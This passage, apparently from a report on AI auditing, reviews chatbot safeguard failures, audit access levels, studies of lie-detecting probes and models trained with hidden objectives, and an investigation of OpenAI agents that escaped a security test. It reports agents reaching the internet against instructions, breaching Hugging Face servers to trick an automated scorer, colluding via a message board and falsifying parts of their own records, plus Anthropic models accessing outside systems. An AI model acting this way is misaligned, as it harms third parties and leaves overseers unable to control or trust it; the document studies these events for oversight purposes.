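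xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies". Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened an investigation into X in the same week as the second set of limits, and LBC described the limits as a response to it. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, also investigated. Pressure from governments evidently produced a quick fix, but officials who praised it on the day of the announcement could not yet have known how well it worked.

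### ChatGPT and users in crisis

Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained the models behind ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and refer people to crisis lines. Separate software, called a classifier, checks the model's answers and blocks those that break the rules. In very long sessions ChatGPT also suggests taking a break.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in the spring of 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and coached him towards suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the case was the first of its kind against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the parents also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations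 were but did not end them, which would mean the failure was in the product's response rather than in detection.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI added that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through answers it should have blocked.

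OpenAI disputes that it caused Adam's death. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company says that he had suicidal thoughts for years, consulted other sources, and misled ChatGPT about his purpose, and that ChatGPT suggested more than a hundred times that he contact crisis services. Even if all of this is true, counting correct responses can be a poor way to measure protection, because a test that checked only whether ChatGPT suggested crisis services would have recorded each of those suggestions as a success.

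OpenAI has since changed much of the system:

- In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model. It reported over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than with GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case.
- In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which can notify parents about a teenager's use. It also planned to route sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer, as it said in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*.
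- After work with more than 170 mental health experts, it reported a drop of 65 to 80% in responses that fell short of its standard, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*.
- In February 2026 it described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).
- In May 2026 it began offering adults the option to name someone whom it may alert if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern, a feature it presented in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).
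- It also gave the model short summaries of earlier warning signs. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases.

These changes address the weaknesses that OpenAI admitted, and the improvements may well be large. But the company measured them against its own definition of a good response, and a percentage reduction is a poor guide to how many people remain at risk. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. As an illustration, if one in 10,000 of them had been getting an inadequate response, that would be 90,000 people a week, and a reduction of 65 to 80% would leave between 18,000 and 31,500.

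OpenAI began training its models for these situations in early 2023, but in 2026 it described its simulations of extended conversations as new. Long conversations were an ordinary use of the product throughout that period, so a requirement to test them could have exposed the weakness earlier, though it would not necessarily have fixed it. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was still researching how to make the safeguards hold across multiple conversations, which suggests that the problem was technical as well as institutional.

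One later lawsuit concerns a death that occurred after several of the changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The allegations are unproven. His father said the family had thought their son was safe and "were not worried", and parental controls offer little to parents who see no reason to set them up.

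The Raine case has not produced a verdict. It is one of the suits that California's courts are handling together in San Francisco, according to the court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August 2026. By December the number of suits had grown to 33. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects in a product.

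On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints describe some of the company's safeguards as easy to circumvent, and that Florida had brought a similar case in June. The suits make the gap between how a safeguard is advertised and how it performs a legal issue in itself.

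### Why launches and short tests mislead

A safety feature can pass its test and still prevent little harm if few people use it. Suppose a tool halves the risk for everyone who uses it. If it is off by default and 10% of users turn it on, total harm falls by about 5%, assuming those users face average risk. If it is on by default and 90% keep it on, harm falls by 45%. The 5% figure may be too high, because the teenagers most at risk may be the least likely to look for a safety setting.

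Long use has a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot's safeguard works in 99.9% of risky exchanges and that failures are independent. It has a 99% chance of getting through a test of ten exchanges without a failure, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more users would see none, while a few would see many. If safety training degrades as a conversation gets longer, as OpenAI says it can, later exchanges are also riskier than the short test suggests.

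People who want to defeat a safeguard can try again. If a filter stops 90% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting past it at least once. A company can respond by limiting repeated attempts or suspending the account, but a test that scores each request separately would not show whether the company does this.

Each of these weaknesses requires a different test. Outsiders with ordinary accounts can check default settings and make repeated attempts, which is how they found the gaps in Instagram and Grok without the companies' help. They can also hold long conversations with a chatbot, though at some expense. They cannot find out how many teenagers accepted a message from an adult whom Instagram had recommended, or in what share of real conversations ChatGPT's safeguards failed, because Meta and OpenAI hold those records.

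## What an auditor can establish with each kind of access

What an auditor can conclude depends on which of three kinds of access they have, alone or in combination.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What they can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | How the tested version responds to the chosen inputs | Failures those inputs did not trigger, and their causes |
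| White-box | The model's weights and activations, and the ability to retrain it | Some abilities and weaknesses that ordinary testing misses | What the company knew, and how people use the product |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and staff | How the company built the system, what it knew, and what the system did to real users | Anything nobody recorded, or that the company left out |

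Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Some auditors get grey-box access, which is between black-box and white-box access. It might include the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer, but not the weights.

### What inputs and outputs can show

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited. The auditor can test new situations without waiting for them to arise, can easily repeat a query, and does not need to know how the system works.

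For a question such as whether a hiring tool favours men, the main limit is the number of cases the auditor can test. Suppose the tool selects about half the applicants in each of two groups. If the auditor tests n people per group, the 95% margin of error on the demographic parity gap is about 1.96 × √(0.5/n), where 0.5 is the sum of the two groups' per-applicant variances (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each). A margin of 5 percentage points needs about 770 people per group, and 2 points needs about 4,800.

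Small audits can be very imprecise. If an auditor found that a tool selected 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the true gap in selection rates would probably lie between 4 and 32 percentage points. Access to the model's weights would not fix this, because the auditor would still need data on more applicants.

Detecting rare failures takes even more tests. If a model passes n independent random tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such tests, the rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million conversations. This limit applies only if the test inputs resemble what real users send.

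Black-box results apply only to the version the auditor tested, so Cen and Alur go too far when they call them guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. Grok stopped making most sexualised images in public posts while it still made them in private, so a test of one would have misled an auditor about the other. Brundage and colleagues add that a company can change a system's behaviour without changing the model, for example by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool.

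### The argument for looking inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for deeper access. They point out that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors who can only query it must guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. These auditors also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model itself may be safe, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model.

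A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the system for explanations doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations often don't match how the models produced their answers.

White-box access also lets an auditor calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search directly for inputs that cause failures. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. An auditor can do some of this without the company's help. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working with an open model, whose internals they could see, and then trying the attacks on the closed models.

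Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but finding no difference proves little about questions the auditor did not ask. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot pander to them. This is stronger evidence, but it is not conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed. Success would not prove pandering either, because the model might represent a user's politics without using them in its answers.

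Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA rejected the argument in her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She wrote that an audit should determine whether a system is harming people, and the engineers can work out why. In her view, if a system consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning does not matter. She also saw a conflict of interest in combining the two jobs, because auditors paid to repair problems have a reason to look for ones they can repair.

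O'Neil denied that black-box auditors have to guess at relevant inputs. She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. But that data comes from companies that cooperate or from regulators that insist on it, so it is a form of outside-the-box access. Her reply is a good defence of auditing without a model's internals, but it is much weaker when the auditor has only an ordinary account.

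The two sides also focus on different harms. Lending discrimination leaves a record of past decisions that an auditor can count, but a backdoor may leave no trace until someone uses it.

### Varying access, data and computing power together

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the dispute experimentally. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, and trained it on examples with known answers. They varied three resources at once: the probe's access to the model, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which stood for computing power. A neural network processes an input in successive layers, so they could increase access in steps. The probe first saw only the model's output, then the raw scores or probabilities behind it, and then one hidden layer after another. They ran each combination 64 times.

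In the first task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap of small classifiers, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the outputs already contain everything needed to calculate the gap.

This supports O'Neil, at least for audits of this kind. It also gives some support to Google's 2021 claim to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues had called that claim unsubstantiated.

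The second task was to detect falsified evidence, using the probe to tell whether an answer reported by a developer was really the model's answer to the question asked. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

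With access only to the model's predictions, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it used. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With all of this access, the average was about 0.69, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

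Auditors who rely on results that a company supplies need some way to verify them. For example, Guidehouse's figures on housing ads matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta did its sums correctly, but it doesn't verify the totals that Meta supplied. There is no sign that Meta falsified the totals.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four large language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Some of the models' instructions told them to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model otherwise answered correctly about the same statement. The probe saw the user's question and the model's reply but not the instruction to lie. These are the average AUROC scores:

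| Transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

More data made up for most of the missing access. Almost all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the probe's score. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so full access helped much more on Mistral.

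A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. If 1% of 10,000 replies are lies, the detector will flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only about one flag in 12 will be correct. An auditor could use such a detector to choose transcripts for closer reading, but not to prove that a particular reply was a lie.

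The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one unfamiliar kind, a model chose a different answer under pressure than it did in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on these lies. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. They may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor looking for a kind of deception nobody has seen yet would face the same difficulty.

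The experiment is a limited test of Casper and colleagues' argument. It covered reading a model's activations, but not retraining the model or using its internals to search for failures. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. Many of the reported scores are the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor could not select runs that way. A better-designed probe might get more out of the same access, though.

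### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks of the AI company Anthropic and his colleagues turned this problem into a game by training a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams of people then investigated the model. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

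The game is often relevant to arguments for deeper access, but a single failure by one team is weak evidence. The comparison also combines white-box access (the weights) with outside-the-box access (the training data), so we can't tell from the result alone which of them mattered.

A larger experiment suggests a different conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and not to confess it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

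With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tools were black-box tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts. In one, the target continued a piece of raw text instead of replying in a chat, and success rose to 58%. In others, the target wrote the user's next message or continued an answer that someone else had begun, and success rose to between 51% and 54%.

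White-box tools helped on only some of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues had taught some models their behaviour with documents describing it, and others with example conversations. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-taught models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on similar models taught with conversations. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

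Sometimes a tool uncovered useful evidence but the agent ignored it, could not separate it from the noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable auditor might do better, so the results do not settle how useful white-box methods are in general. They do show that the value of access depends on the auditor's ability to use it. They also complicate the idea that black-box access is the least a company can offer. The three best tools used no internals, but an ordinary chat window does not let a user write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format.

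The best tool failed in 42% of runs, even with ten guesses. It helped mostly on models taught through documents. Its gains largely disappeared on models that were taught through conversations and given the stronger training against confession. A clean result from such an audit would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior.

### What surrounds the model

Auditors need outside-the-box access, above all to a company's logs, to learn how often a harm occurs in use. Development records can also point them to likely problems. Casper and colleagues note that if unrepresentative people produced the training data, a model may have absorbed their biases. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. Internal test results save auditors from repeating work and show how a company responded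 to poor results, which matters for enforcement because a regulator will usually want to know whether the company ignored a known problem.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who examines only a company's public product can assess it correctly and still miss dangers elsewhere in the company. The company may have other versions of the model with weaker safeguards, for its own staff or for particular customers. It may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the public service's filters.

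An auditor with outside-the-box access relies on records that the company holds, and the company can leave things out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors choose logs at random, compare private documents with public statements, and give employees a protected way to report omissions. They also suggest checking how the company used its computing power, which might reveal a large undisclosed training run. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

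### Two scales for describing access

"Independent experts tested this model" can describe anything from a few days of queries to years of inspection. Two groups have proposed scales that would make such statements more precise. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot rule out | Rough cost |
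|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
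| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

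The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The second scale interprets the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose legal force is a separate matter. The Code tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it in practical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels that they believe match standards in the Code:

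- AL1 matches "best practice". Evaluators send queries and read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. They can switch off the filters and test versions without safety training. They also get basic information about the training data and more detail about the safeguards.
- AL2 matches "the state of the art". Evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities behind its answers, and read a detailed description of the company's own tests.
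- AL3 covers "more innovative" methods. Evaluators get full access to activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports.

These levels are the researchers' reading of the Code, not official definitions. Even AL1, which they call black-box, gives evaluators far more access than a customer gets. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies to provide, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

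What an auditor can establish also depends on how much time they have. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The outside researchers who examined a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents could not even query the main model involved.

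Both scales would make audits easier to compare, but nobody has shown that auditors find more problems in practice at each higher level. Stephen Casper co-wrote both proposals and the 2024 paper, so the proposals are not independent support for its argument. Goyal and colleagues recommend setting access, data and computing power together for each type of audit, which fits their results better than a single scale. For a fairness audit, a company could reasonably refuse access to activations and provide more records instead. For an audit meant to detect falsified answers, predictions alone would not be an adequate substitute for that access, however many the company provided.

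### Leaks, trade secrets and privacy

Companies have security reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, supported by Google, drew on 39 experts to list the risks. Someone might steal the model, tamper with it, find ways around its safeguards, or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. Staff might expose files by accident, criminals might steal an evaluator's password, and an account might stay open after the evaluation ends.

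The most relevant example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But a white-box audit does not require a developer to let copies leave its control, as Meta did. Most of the report's other examples do not involve auditors, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

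Some of the risks already exist because companies sell access to their models. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. But deeper access adds to the danger. Charnock and colleagues note that someone could use the probabilities behind a model's answers to work out parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally.

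To reduce the risk of leaks, auditors can work at the company's offices, on its computers, under a confidentiality agreement. Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. In company mergers, "clean teams" study a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could reduce the risk from auditors to roughly that from employees. Employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

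Companies can also grant access in stages and limit each auditor to what the task requires. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record every file an auditor opens. Auditors could run white-box tests on a model through a specially built interface while its weights stay on the company's servers. Such an interface is difficult to design because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from other information. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for companies to contest particular requests.

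Privacy is harder to protect when the evidence is people's conversations or personal records. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. Casper and colleagues describe a more systematic method, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real ones. Both methods protect personal data, but the auditor has to trust the organization being audited to run the tests honestly.

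Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement, such as that a particular model produced a certain test score, without revealing the model or the data. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, lets an auditor test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried enclaves with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large models. A proof about one model also would not show that customers are using the same one, so auditors would still have to check the product itself.

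## Access on the company's terms

An auditor who wants more access to a frontier model than a customer has usually needs the developer's consent. The developer can then decide which questions the auditor may pursue, how long they have, what data they see and what they may publish. Each of these terms can limit the findings even when everyone involved is honest. The most detailed public account of such terms comes from an investigation in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a security test.

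### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, able to carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

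The agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes several warnings that came before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
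- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its security tests on July 7. The leaders in charge of incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

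Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on July 20, after an alert about its internal systems.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on internal coding work and not on research tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside investigators had no mandate to check that claim.

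### Seven questions

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published their findings four weeks later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

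The agreement covered the period from June 26 to July 13 and allowed seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

The answers went well beyond what OpenAI had made public. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding each other.

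One answer was less complete because, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had not disclosed the specific prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarised the instructions, which told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

The investigators agreed not to cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. The dates covered by the investigation excluded the warning in May and most of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13. The agents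 read 956 stored secrets in that attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

These limits matter most for judging responsibility. The warnings of June 27 and July 5 fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators could not examine why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and said it was still reviewing its procedures. It also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but this made CrowdStrike a second-party auditor. The public therefore has to rely almost entirely on OpenAI to learn what its staff did, although it can rely on outsiders for much of what the agents did.

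### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. It gave them about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning) that it had selected itself. They asked for more and received about 200 others. The full record of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

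OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6, and they tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, and 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

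The investigators had already proposed a much broader set of data on August 3. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI agreed because collecting the data would take substantial time. After reading a draft that described the gaps, OpenAI collected a larger set anyway and invited them back for August 15 and 16. The investigators estimated that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced each one.

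The additional data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. A report based on the original two days would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but the investigators' right to publish the limits of their evidence probably helped, since a report covering only a third of the activity would have reflected poorly on both sides.

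The investigators never got access to the main model, an unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after such an incident, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under slightly different conditions, which is the most direct way to find out why it behaved as it did.

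Time was also short for the amount of evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, reading 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them free credits to use its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues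 did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

With more time, the investigators would still have needed AI to read the transcripts, but they could have checked more of the results by hand or repeated the analysis with another developer's model.

### The right to redact

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They state in a notice at the top of the report that it had not, except where they note otherwise.

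The redactions the investigators describe mostly concern trade secrets. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, along with various quantities. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version of the report had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. Readers can't check a paraphrase against the original, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what the original meant.

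OpenAI also commented on drafts of the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

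Few auditors admit this so openly. The admission also points to a weakness in redaction notices, which can show readers that the company removed text but not that the investigators softened a criticism before the company saw it. There is no evidence that this changed any finding. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so the pressure came from its need for future access. A rule against payment would not have removed that pressure.

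Wijk and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Some online critics strongly disagreed, objecting to the small team, the narrow questions and the lack of access to the main model. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the investigators next time. This critic wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that a law should require this after serious incidents.

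The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's own account. Thezvi was disappointed that OpenAI's account left most of the important questions unanswered and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture.

The critics are right about the terms, but the terms are not reason enough to dismiss the findings. The investigators published damaging details, tested whether their data was complete and corrected a common misunderstanding of the agents' motive. Their report is good evidence about the agents but a poor basis for judging OpenAI, and the company should not cite it as an independent review of its conduct. Someone with legal powers could still conduct one. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other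 states had asked the company to preserve documents.

### Other agreements with METR

The day before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. It wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would run all the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and ask whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. For a more thorough study, they could remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

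METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was the narrower kind. Anthropic accepted broader terms in September 2026, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected.

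| | METR's proposal | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, longer if both agree |
| Records | Complete transcripts, searches of training data | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from July 7 to 13 | Transcripts from beyond the incident periods |
| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

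While assembling transcripts for METR in August, in preparation for the investigation, Anthropic discovered a set that its own search had missed, which led it to the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its first account of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that their behaviour was misaligned. A company that has to explain an incident quickly may accept the more comfortable explanation without intending to mislead, which is a good reason to give outsiders time as well as data.

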